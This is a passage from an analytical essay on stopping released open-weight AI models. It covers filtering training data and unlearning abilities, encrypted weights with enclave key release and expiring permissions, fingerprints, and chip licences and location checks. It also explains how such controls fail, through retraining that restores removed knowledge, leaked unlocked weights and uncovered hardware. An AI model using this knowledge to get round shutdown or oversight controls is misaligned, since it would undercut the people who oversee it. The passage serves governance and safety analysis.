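Since a developer cannot count on withdrawing a model later, it can try to make sure before release that the model lacks the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the gpt-oss training data. It also fine-tuned the larger model for harmful biological and cyber tasks, as an attacker might. It concluded that even this version fell short of the "High" capability level in its safety framework. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the fine-tuned version's score, so OpenAI judged that the release would add little to what attackers could do.

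Researchers have worked for several years on weights that resist harmful retraining. *Self-Destructing Models* (2023), by Peter Henderson and colleagues at Stanford, was an early paper on this. Its models were harder to adapt to harmful tasks, but they did not delete themselves, as the title might suggest. Henderson and Lemley describe the method as a first step that significantly increases the resources an attacker needs, and accept that an attacker with unlimited resources could always overcome it.

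*Deep Ignorance* has some of the strongest results so far. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether they could keep a model from learning dangerous material in the first place. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on the full data and the others on data from which they had removed documents related to biological weapons.

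Their filter worked in two stages. A program first searched each document for a list of suspicious terms, and more than 90% of documents passed without further checks. The team then used a small AI classifier to choose which of the remaining documents to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In a stricter version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search had caught, or 8 to 9% of the data.

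To avoid working with dangerous information, the researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public test on related but harmless biology. They found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this four-option test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests.

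The team then tried to teach the missing knowledge back to the filtered models, which remained substantially resistant through 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning the filtered models on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge.

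This is a large improvement, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Their whole retraining run took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good training material than running the training, since creating the WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it might if the model had a search tool. Adding a second safeguard helped with this, but no combination they tested withstood further training combined with dangerous information in the prompt.

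Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suspect that a model needs no specialised knowledge to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request, so there is no small set of documents to remove. A tendency to delete users' files would probably be hard to filter out for the same reason.

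Filtering has an advantage over any stop order because it affects every copy from the day of release, including those on offline machines, without anyone having to find the copies or send them a signal. But the model keeps running with all its other abilities. If someone discovers a new danger a year later, the developer can only publish another model and hope that people switch. Filtering limits the harm that a copy can do, so a shutdown may be needed less often, but it does not enable anyone to shut the copy down.

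### Removing an ability after training

Filtering also requires a developer to decide what to leave out before training, but the developer may discover a dangerous ability only when testing the finished model. Removing the ability from the finished weights before release would be far cheaper than training the model again.

Proud and Fram tested whether any existing method can remove a chosen ability from a model, withstand attempts to restore it and leave related skills intact. They used public models with between 67 million and 8 billion parameters. In place of dangerous abilities, they tried to remove harmless ones such as geography, facts about films and programming in Perl. None of the methods met all three requirements.

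Some of the knowledge the researchers tried to suppress remained in the models. Two models trained to hide certain geography facts refused all 159 direct questions about them. But when the researchers offered possible answers and asked for a yes or no on each, the responses identified the correct answer 90.8% of the time when it was among the options, compared with 96.2% for the model without this training. Over all 159 facts, though, this procedure did no better than the small model that had suggested the options, so an attacker would have gained little from it in this case.

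Removing a skill raised a different problem, because performance could drop so suddenly that it was hard to stop at the right moment, before other skills suffered. The original 8-billion-parameter model solved about 94% of the Perl test problems. In one run that edited every layer, that share declined slowly at first and then fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. When the researchers tried to stop five similar runs automatically, three damaged the model's ability in Bash, another programming language, before they had removed enough Perl. All five runs that edited a single layer reached the target without exceeding the limits on damage to other skills. But after further training on just eight examples, each of these models regained at least half of the performance it had lost.

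The researchers also found that small edits can disappear when a developer saves the finished model. Released files often store numbers less precisely than training does, so rounding can cancel a slight change. In two early runs, the measured effect of the removal was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies than in the versions still in training. A developer that tests only the training version could therefore publish a model with more of the unwanted ability than its tests showed. Proud and Fram recommend testing the exact version that people will run.

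Proud and Fram conclude that removal after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. Their experiments are small and use harmless tasks, so the results may not carry over to a model the size of Ergo. Better methods may appear, and they plan to keep looking, partly because they think open-weight models have not yet reached the level at which removal becomes critical. They may have less time than that suggests in cybersecurity, given what Epoch AI found GLM 5.3 could already do.

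## Releasing a model that runs only with a key

In cryptographic licensing, the developer encrypts the weights before release and arranges for the key to go only to machines that meet its conditions. The holder has the whole model on their own computer but can run it only while whoever controls the keys allows it.

Encryption alone cannot protect a model's weights while the model runs, because a computer has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes an encrypted file format for models that obtains keys from a remote service and needs no special hardware. The format protects a file that someone copies or intercepts, but when the model runs, the decrypted weights are in the memory of a computer that the user controls. Stronger schemes therefore use a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor designed to prevent the machine's owner from reading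 its contents.

### From locked file to running model

The chip maker NVIDIA has published a blueprint for running proprietary models in customers' own data centres. Its enclave covers a virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer, together with the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the calculation. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model starts as follows:

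1. The developer encrypts the weights, builds and signs the software that will run them, and writes a policy on which software and hardware may receive the key.
2. The customer starts the developer's software inside the enclave.
3. A verifier sends a fresh random number. The hardware replies with an attestation, a signed statement about the processors and software in use. The statement includes the random number, so nobody can pass off an old one as new.
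4. The verifier compares the attestation with the policy and rejects it if, for example, someone has changed the software or switched off a security feature.
5. A key service sends the key into the enclave.
6. The software decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* explains that the weights stay encrypted outside the enclave and that the developer's software has no remote login. The customer can send prompts and receive answers but cannot read the weights, and the developer does not see the prompts.

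Attestation distinguishes this from an ordinary check-in, which the holder can avoid by using a different program. Here, a different program produces a different attestation, so the key service withholds the key.

### What a stop order does, and how long it takes

The key service can stop a locked model by refusing to issue the next key. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* calls this "emergency disablement" and asks for a documented authority to order it and a procedure for recovery. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, decryption should then fail when the machine or the service next starts.

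If the software checks for a key only at startup, withholding the key won't stop a model that is already running until somebody restarts it. To stop it sooner, the developer must issue permissions that expire. The software must then request a new one at set intervals and shut down if none arrives.

Suppose 3,000 machines run a model on 30-day permissions, with renewal dates spread evenly over the month. After a stop order, the key service refuses every renewal, and 100 machines stop each day. After ten days, 2,000 are still running, and the last 100 stop on day 30. The average machine runs for 15 days after the order. In general, if permissions last T days and renewal dates are evenly spread, a machine can run for up to T days after the order and runs for T/2 days on average. The share still running after t days is 1 − t/T.

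The average assumes that renewals are spread evenly. If every customer renews on the first of the month, a shutdown order issued on the second leaves all 3,000 machines running for about four more weeks.

One-day permissions would cut the longest delay to 24 hours and the average to 12, but they would also make customers far more dependent on the key service. If the service failed for a day, every machine would stop, whereas with 30-day permissions only about one in thirty would need renewal that day. A hospital might therefore refuse daily renewal even if it would accept monthly renewal.

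An expiring permission, like a fixed expiry date, works without anyone having to find the copy or send it a signal. The copy stops only if the enclave enforces the expiry and the holder cannot set back the clock it uses.

A key service could also disable only part of a model. *SECNEURON* (2025) proposes encrypting groups of a local model's internal units so that different keys enable different tasks. In one example, switching a phone to child mode stops its model from producing some social content, without a new download. A developer that discovered one dangerous ability might be able to withhold the key for it and leave the rest of the model running, provided the ability depends on units that the scheme can separate from the others.

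### Permission for every answer

The most ambitious published proposal, *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), would require the owner's permission for each request. It describes a kind of model that is open-access, monetizable and loyal. Anyone could download it and run it locally, its owner could charge for each use, and it would work properly only for uses the owner had approved.

The user sends the owner a code computed from the prompt, though the code need not reveal the prompt. If the owner approves, it returns a permission valid only for that prompt. With a valid permission, the model's answer must stay within a small set distance of the original model's answer; otherwise it must fall outside that distance, which makes it less useful. A stop order would take effect at the next new prompt, with no 30-day wait, but the user would need a connection for every request.

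The difficulty is building a model whose holder cannot remove the permission check. Cheng and colleagues compare several ways to do it. Homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate on data without decrypting it, gives the strongest guarantee. The user's machine would produce an encrypted answer that only the owner could decrypt, so the owner could stop the model by refusing to decrypt its answers. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the model would run 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. An answer that now takes ten seconds would take between nearly three hours and more than eleven days.

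They also considered enclaves, but wrote that GPUs with this protection were not yet available for large models. NVIDIA's current processors offer it for models of that size.

OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues consider ready to deploy, detects unauthorised use but does not block it. The owner trains secret question-and-answer pairs, called fingerprints, into the model. Companies that host it sign a licence, put down a deposit and report every use. Inspectors send the secret questions to public services. If a service gives the secret answer and has no record of permission for that request, the company loses its deposit. A company that hides a tenth of its requests would have about a 1 in 200 chance of escaping 50 checks (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005).

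In a model with about 7 billion parameters, the team could embed roughly 1,000 fingerprints with little loss of accuracy. When they embedded up to 2,000, at least half survived ordinary fine-tuning. After a stop order, fingerprints could help an investigator recognise a renamed copy behind a public website, but they would not help with a copy that accepts no outside requests.

### Slower copies and copies tied to one machine

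Other schemes were designed to protect a developer's property and are less useful for shutdown. *Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to release a deliberately slow version of a model. The method, TaylorMLP, replaces some of the weights with the terms of a Taylor series, a sum that approximates a function more closely but takes more calculation as terms are added. With the longest series tested, Llama 3 8B took 0.324 seconds per token instead of 0.031, so a 500-token answer would take over two and a half minutes instead of about 16 seconds. The slow version's average score on four tests was 44.1%, compared with 44.0% for the original.

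Anyone can try the slow version on private data, then ask the developer for the real weights. The developer can refuse new applicants after a stop order, but the slow copies never expire, and a user who already has the real weights has an ordinary unlocked model.

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to tie a model to particular chips. Under soft locking, the model still runs on other hardware but is slower or less accurate. Under hard locking, software scrambles the weights using a physical characteristic of the approved device, and the model produces nothing useful without that device. The paper rates the computing overhead as small for soft locks and small to moderate for hard ones, and warns that none of its mechanisms provides security on its own. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) also proposes using a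 device's secure hardware to prevent the transfer of licensed weights to another device.

This kind of lock limits where a model runs, but not how long it runs. The owner of an approved device could ignore a stop order unless the lock also had an expiry date.

Partial locks have a similar gap. In *LoREnc* (2026), the developer encrypts selected parts of a model and keeps the keys in secure hardware. The method aims to make the missing parts hard to recover in practice, without a mathematical guarantee. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) uses a small set of the most influential weights as the key, so that an authorised user can adapt the model by changing only those weights. It leaves policies for replacing and revoking keys to later work, although a stop order would depend on them.

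### Speed and current use

Enclaves used to be too slow or too small for large models, but recent measurements are much better. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two models on one H100, an older NVIDIA processor, with and without the protection. With it, total output fell by 15.0% for the smaller model and 17.5% for the larger. (They report 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower speed.) The first token took 22% and 28% longer to arrive. The machine was not fully secured during the test, because the team had switched off a security feature called Secure Boot.

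Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested eight of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell processors and found a performance loss of only 1 to 3% in well-configured systems, but 30 to 40% with standard software settings. The processors calculate as fast as before, and the delay comes from encrypting the commands they receive and the traffic between them. Training inside the enclave was 10 to 13% slower, which matters to customers who want to fine-tune a locked model. Asad and Grunseid work at the company Confidential.ai and may have an interest in a low figure, but they compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine. Much of the difference from the H100 result could come from the software settings rather than the newer chip.

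Encryption of this kind should not affect accuracy, because the processor works with the original weights once it has decrypted them.

| Scheme | Reported cost | Effect of a stop order on existing copies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclaves on NVIDIA processors | 1–3% slower if well configured, 30–40% with standard settings | The next start fails, or the next renewal if permissions expire | In commercial use for proprietary models |
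| OML with homomorphic encryption | 1,000 to 100,000 times slower | The owner stops unlocking answers | Design only |
| OML 1.0 | Almost no slowdown | None directly, though it helps identify public services that continue | Tested by its designers, who call it deployable |
| TaylorMLP | About 4 to 10 times slower on Llama 3 8B, with accuracy almost unchanged | None | Research prototype |
| Hardware locking | Small to moderate, by its designers' own rating | None on approved devices | Research prototype |

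NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names companies that use its enclaves to protect weights on customers' premises, including the voice AI company Deepgram, and Dell working with SpaceXAI. NVIDIA also says the technology allows Google to offer its Gemini models in customers' own data centres. All these models are closed and go to known customers under contract. A public release would be a much harder test of the technology, because anyone could download the model anonymously.

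### What the obfuscation proof rules out

Enclaves require everyone to trust the chip maker. Program obfuscation might avoid this by rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand how it works. If the obfuscation were good enough, the holder of a model could not find and remove the permission check, even on an ordinary computer.

The strongest standard, virtual black-box obfuscation, requires that someone with the rewritten program learn no more from it than they could by entering inputs and observing outputs. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program. According to *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024), they constructed special programs whose secrets can be recovered however the programs are rewritten. *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020) showed that storing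 the rewritten program as a quantum state does not avoid this limit.

The proof rules out a universal method, but it does not show that any particular language model is impossible to obfuscate. Researchers have obfuscated some narrow classes of programs, such as those that only check whether an input matches one secret value. The proof also leaves room for weaker standards. The 2017 survey *On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation* describes one called indistinguishability obfuscation. A method meets this standard if nobody can tell which of two programs an obfuscated version came from, provided the two are similar in size and speed and always give the same outputs.

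This weaker standard would be enough for a locked model. Cheng and colleagues prove that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for a class of models, someone could build an OML model that resists copying and forged permissions. They also prove that no such scheme can be perfectly secure against someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited approved answers, because the answers eventually reveal what the model does. An owner would therefore have to limit how many answers they approve.

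However, meeting the weaker standard would not make the stronger one achievable. Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) showed in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* that if indistinguishability obfuscation works for all programs, black-box obfuscation fails for many more of them than Barak's team had established, at least when an attacker has certain additional information. These programs include common building blocks of encryption.

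So a software lock is mathematically possible in principle, but the obfuscation methods that Cheng and colleagues consider usable today have no proof of security. Even a perfect method would not provide a shutdown by itself. An obfuscated program keeps behaving the same way unless it needs something from outside, so the developer would still have to run a service that issues permissions and can refuse them.

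### Trust, keys and offline users

For now, a locked release depends on hardware. When the key service accepts an attestation, it relies on the chip maker's signature and the design behind it. Published research has found weaknesses in secure enclaves. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks and side channels (indirect leaks of information from a working machine) from the design's protections. These exclusions matter more for a downloaded model than for one in a guarded data centre, because the person the lock is meant to restrain has the machine in their own building.

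The key service needs a trustworthy operator too. In NVIDIA's blueprint, the developer loads its keys into a service on the customer's premises, and the design offers no protection if the administrator of that service is compromised. This arrangement suits two companies that want to cooperate, but enforcing a stop order against an unwilling customer requires someone else to control the keys.

Whoever controls the keys can stop every copy, with or without a good reason, and a government can order them to do so. If Fable 5 had been running under a lock in foreign data centres in June 2026, the US directive could have applied to its key renewals as well. Foreign buyers would probably weigh that risk before depending on a locked American model.

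Offline users are less of a problem here than for other kinds of remote control, because a disconnected machine's permission still expires. Google sells a fully disconnected version of its on-premises cloud, which Sambi (2026), a Google vice president, presents as a way to run Gemini without giving up control over data. Offline customers can bring in a new permission on a drive, but since this is a nuisance, they would want permissions that last a long time. With a one-year permission, a model could keep running for up to a year after a stop order, and for six months on average.

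The most serious weakness is that one unprotected copy defeats the scheme. Anyone who obtains the unlocked weights, from a customer's machine or from the developer, can publish them as ordinary files. Refusing renewals would then stop only the customers who still used the locked version. The risk grows with the number of machines. If each of 3,000 machines had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 95%.

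A developer could reduce the risk by allowing only the best-protected chips, but that would exclude many users. Of ten AI chips that Clifford and colleagues compared in 2024, only NVIDIA's H100 and H200 had a secure enclave. The blogger elsiejang1 notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's own AI chips did not yet support the technology, and that weights are only as secure as the weakest chip or data centre that runs them. Locking therefore works best for a small number of vetted customers with approved hardware, which is how companies use it today.

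### Whether a locked model is still open-weight

People who build locked models disagree about what to call them. *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025), written by researchers who worked on OML, calls for models that are open source yet owned and governed by the community that builds them. It takes openness to mean that anyone can get access without asking to join, which it considers compatible with requiring approval for each use. The OML paper compares such a model to ordinary commercial software, which people can copy and run on their own machines without seeing how it works. Users would keep some of the main benefits of an open-weight model, because their data would stay on their own machines and the owner could not swap the model without telling them.

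The opposing view is that a locked model is not open-weight, because the key holder limits what people can do with it. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter from July 2026, defines open-weight models as those that "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". Anyone may be able to download a locked model, but nobody can inspect its weights, and users can modify or run it only as far as the key holder allows. NVIDIA's blueprint accordingly lists open weights and confidential computing as separate ways to deploy a model, and *CryptoTensors* describes the models it protects as closed-weight.

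The second view fits the usual meaning of the term better, because a person whose permission has expired cannot run the file they have. If Amazon had released Ergo in this form, the software company in the earlier example could not have fine-tuned it without Amazon's approval, or relied on being able to run it the next year. A lock would give Amazon back much of the control that it advertised to Ergo's customers. "Open-access" is a more accurate term for such a model, provided the owner gives permission to anyone who asks.

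## Disabling the chips that models run on

Chips are easier to control than weights because nobody can copy a chip like a file, and only a few companies can make the advanced ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023 (fewer than one in 400,000). A government could therefore require a control in these chips without affecting the ones in cars or washing machines. The control would also cover models that developers have already released.

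Most people who proposed controls that disable chips wanted to enforce export rules or to stop anyone training a dangerous model without permission. The think tank RAND, for example, was looking for technical features that could exempt a chip from export controls, according to the subtitle of its 2024 report, as listed in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. But a released model has already finished training, and the person running it may have bought the chips legally. A control that works well for those original purposes may therefore still be a poor way to stop a released model.

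### Chip licences that expire

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes putting a small protected component called a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module checks for a chip licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator issues for that particular chip, and blocks the chip from operating if the licence has expired. The issuer can therefore stop a chip by withholding its next licence, without sending an "off" command. The delay depends on the renewal period, as it does for a locked model.

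The module would also block a chip whose firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, was out of date. Owners would have to install security fixes to keep their chips running.

Some of the necessary technology already exists. CNAS says that iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to keep out unauthorised apps, and that Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock with a licence. Ansari (2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and reports that RAND compared its own design to Intel's product. In RAND's design, a GPU without a current licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. If a model slowed down in proportion, a 500-token answer that usually takes five seconds would take more than eight minutes.

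The quickest route would be a firmware update. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimated that existing chips could support licensing within a year if they had certain fairly common security features. A later design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), is meant to be much harder to defeat physically. It would spread thousands of security blocks across a new chip, each checking the licence separately. Ansari reports that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million transistors, less than half a percent of the 80 billion on NVIDIA's H100, so space on the chip is not the obstacle.

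Time is a bigger obstacle. Ansari rates hardware off-switches as requiring research and development, a label for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make chips secure enough. Ansari cites a further four years before enough of the new chips would be in use. If the firms began now, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. AI tools may since have shortened the design work, but factories still have to make the chips and customers have to replace their old ones.

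### Licences with a usage budget

A licence can also limit how much work a chip does. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a signed licence that contains a work budget and an expiry date. The chip subtracts the work it does from the budget and stops when the budget runs out or the licence expires. This works even on a machine with no network connection. If a budget would last 30 days at the normal rate, a machine working twice as hard would stop after 15.

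It would be hard to choose a budget that restrained people running a finished model. Producing one token takes roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter the model uses, so a model that uses all of its 20 billion parameters needs about 40 billion operations per token. The European Union's AI Act singles out models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and that many operations would let the 20-billion-parameter model write about 250 trillion tokens. A budget that prevented someone from training a leading model could therefore leave them free to run a smaller one for as long as they liked. A budget tight enough to affect inference would force ordinary customers to keep asking for more.

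The H100 already has counters that record its operations. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for a meter but the weakest against an uncooperative owner, because NVIDIA designed them to find faults and because firmware can access them. More secure meters are still at the research stage.

### Location checks

To check where a chip is, a server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the reply can't have come from more than 600 kilometres away. Servers in several places can narrow down the area.

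Ansari expects a software version to need engineering work but no fundamental research, and cites an estimate that several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Delays in real networks make the location estimate less exact. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country, except near a border, but not the building.

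NVIDIA already offers tracking software. *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* (Mujtaba) described a service for data-centre customers that had no kill switch. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement. The tool covers 100,000 GPUs.

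A location check can disable a chip only if the chip must prove where it is in order to work. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests governments could require this of new chips. Machines with such chips would be unusable when disconnected, including those that laboratories keep offline for good reasons. But a chip in an approved country would pass the check even while running a model that country had banned.

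### Chips that check rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general system called flexHEG. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work. A second processor, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world and monitors the instructions and data that pass through. It can block any job that would break the rules it has been given. It can also produce a signed record of what the chip did, such as how much computing a training run used.

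Both processors sit inside a secure enclosure. If someone tries to break in, the enclosure erases its secret keys and can blow fuses that permanently disable the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers designs that manufacturers would build into new chips and ones they could retrofit to existing hardware.

No complete system exists. According to Ansari, the designers are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to have weaker security and simpler rules. Strong physical protection could take several years to develop. No one has published how much a chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through a second processor.

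For a released model, this design has an advantage over a plain chip licence. The guarantee processor reads the data going into the chip, including the weights, so in principle it could apply a rule to one model without affecting others.

### Stopping one model or the whole machine

Suppose a court orders the software company that fine-tuned Ergo to stop running its version, and the company ignores the order. A regulator that knew which chips the company owned could refuse to renew the chips' licences. The company's version of Ergo would stop when the licences ran out, but so would everything else running on those chips, including the work of any other firms that shared them.

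A chip licence could therefore be a strong penalty against an owner whom the authorities have already identified. CNAS had similar cases in mind, such as an owner who obtained chips in breach of an export agreement or who refuses a legally required check. It also concluded that on-chip controls would need some way to track who owns the chips, but the licence does not reveal which owner is running Ergo.

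To block Ergo without blocking other models, the chip would have to identify it. A list of banned files would miss every fine-tuned or compressed copy. Current methods of identifying a chip's work from the outside are much cruder than this would require. Ansari describes software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy, across ten types of model, from signs such as power use and network traffic. It only had to distinguish training from other kinds of computing, and nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work. Telling one trained language model from another would be far harder, because they all run largely the same kinds of calculation.

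A list of approved models would avoid this problem. In *Resourced Authority*, each licence names a model, a budget and a period. If chips ran only approved models, the software company's version would stop as soon as it lost its approval, and a renamed copy would not run because it had never been approved. But the company, like everyone else who changes a model, would have needed approval to run its fine-tuned version. Public repositories hold millions of models, so the authority would have to approve most of them without looking closely. *Resourced Authority* also accepts that hardware cannot determine whether a model has done harm, so people would still have to decide which approvals to withdraw.

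An authority could instead let every licence lapse. That would stop Ergo on all the chips with the control, along with every other model and a lot of scientific computing. A government seems unlikely to do this over a fault in one model. It makes more sense as a last resort against a danger that nobody can trace to particular machines.

### Which machines a control would miss

The memory that a model's weights need is simple to work out:

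bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 20 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each needs 10 gigabytes (GB). A model with a trillion needs 500 GB. Real models need somewhat more, because the computer also needs working memory and developers often store some of the weights more precisely. The smaller gpt-oss model, with about 20 billion parameters, is a 14 GB download because some of its weights take up more than 4 bits each.

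The formula also gives an estimate of Ergo's parameter count. Its largest version is 2.22 TB. If that version uses 16 bits per parameter, as is common, Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, and the 626 GB version uses about 4.5 bits per parameter.

| Parameters | Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | Hardware with enough room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
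| 20 billion | 4 | 10 GB | A laptop with 16 GB |
| 20 billion | 16 | 40 GB | Two NVIDIA RTX 5090 gaming cards, with 32 GB each |
| 120 billion | 4 | 60 GB | NVIDIA's DGX Spark desktop computer, with 128 GB |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | Eight H200 data-centre GPUs, with 141 GB each |
| 1 trillion | 16 | 2,000 GB | Sixteen H200s |

A control on new data-centre chips would not cover laptops, gaming cards and desktop computers, which can hold models of up to about 120 billion parameters, the size of OpenAI's larger open-weight model. Even a trillion-parameter model can run without data-centre chips. Apple sold its 2025 Mac Studio with up to 512 GB of memory, so two of them linked together could hold the 4-bit version of such a model, though they would run it more slowly. An ordinary server with enough memory and no AI chip could also run it, even more slowly.

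Some of this gap is deliberate. CNAS wanted to apply controls mainly to data-centre chips and saw only a limited role for them in consumer GPUs, if those GPUs came under export controls. O'Gara and colleagues suggested that limiting how many chips people can link together could restrict the most dangerous training without affecting smaller-scale training and inference. That sensibly spares ordinary users a burden, but running a released model is often small-scale inference of this kind.

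The control would also miss data-centre chips already in use, unless their owners installed new firmware. In October 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped six million of its Blackwell GPUs alone. The 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers are less than 2% of that number.

If the number of chips in use doubled every year and every new chip had the control, only one in sixteen would lack it after four years. But the older chips would remain available until they wore out or their owners scrapped them, and eight H200s are enough to run a compressed version of Ergo. The control could therefore affect most large-scale commercial use within a few years of its introduction and still leave plenty of hardware for someone determined to keep a model running.

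*The Closing Window* recommends that governments track down existing stockpiles of chips. It also suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large data centres instead. This would make chips easier to find, but it would make it harder for people to run large open-weight models on their own machines.

### The Chip Security Act

The American bill closest to these proposals is the Chip Security Act, which Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the original bill would have required advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. These could include regular location checks through a server. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it.

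The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its central requirement, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), is a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose this requirement, and could choose among several methods, including on-site audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, worries that a year is too long to wait and that the audits might be announced in advance, since the bill only calls them "periodic".

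As quoted, the bill requires proof of where a chip is but does not require the chip to stop working if it is in the wrong place, so it would not give anyone a way to shut down a model. It applies to chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it would not cover a machine that stays in the United States. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports the bill, described the aim in similar terms: "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

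The bill could still make a later shutdown law easier to enforce, because location records would help identify who holds the chips. How much the records helped would depend on how the chips were tracked. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, written assurances from companies and location signals from the chips. A company's assurance would add little to what its customers had already told it.

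In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA representatives had said privately, though never in writing, that the company could do the tracking. NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine. NVIDIA's decision to require neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence fits Foster's account, at least for tracking by software.

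The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but its prospects had improved. Congressional leaders wanted to attach it, with two other bills on chip exports, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that national security allegations involving NVIDIA were likely to help the measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, agreed to it on 3 December. Both chambers still had to pass the final text. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave up to a 65% chance that at least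 a couple of the chip measures under discussion would pass.

### Kill switches, back doors and trust

The dispute over disabling chips became public in the summer of 2025. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain possible back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Vietnam Star, a news site, reports that Chinese officials also warned the company against adding tracking features.

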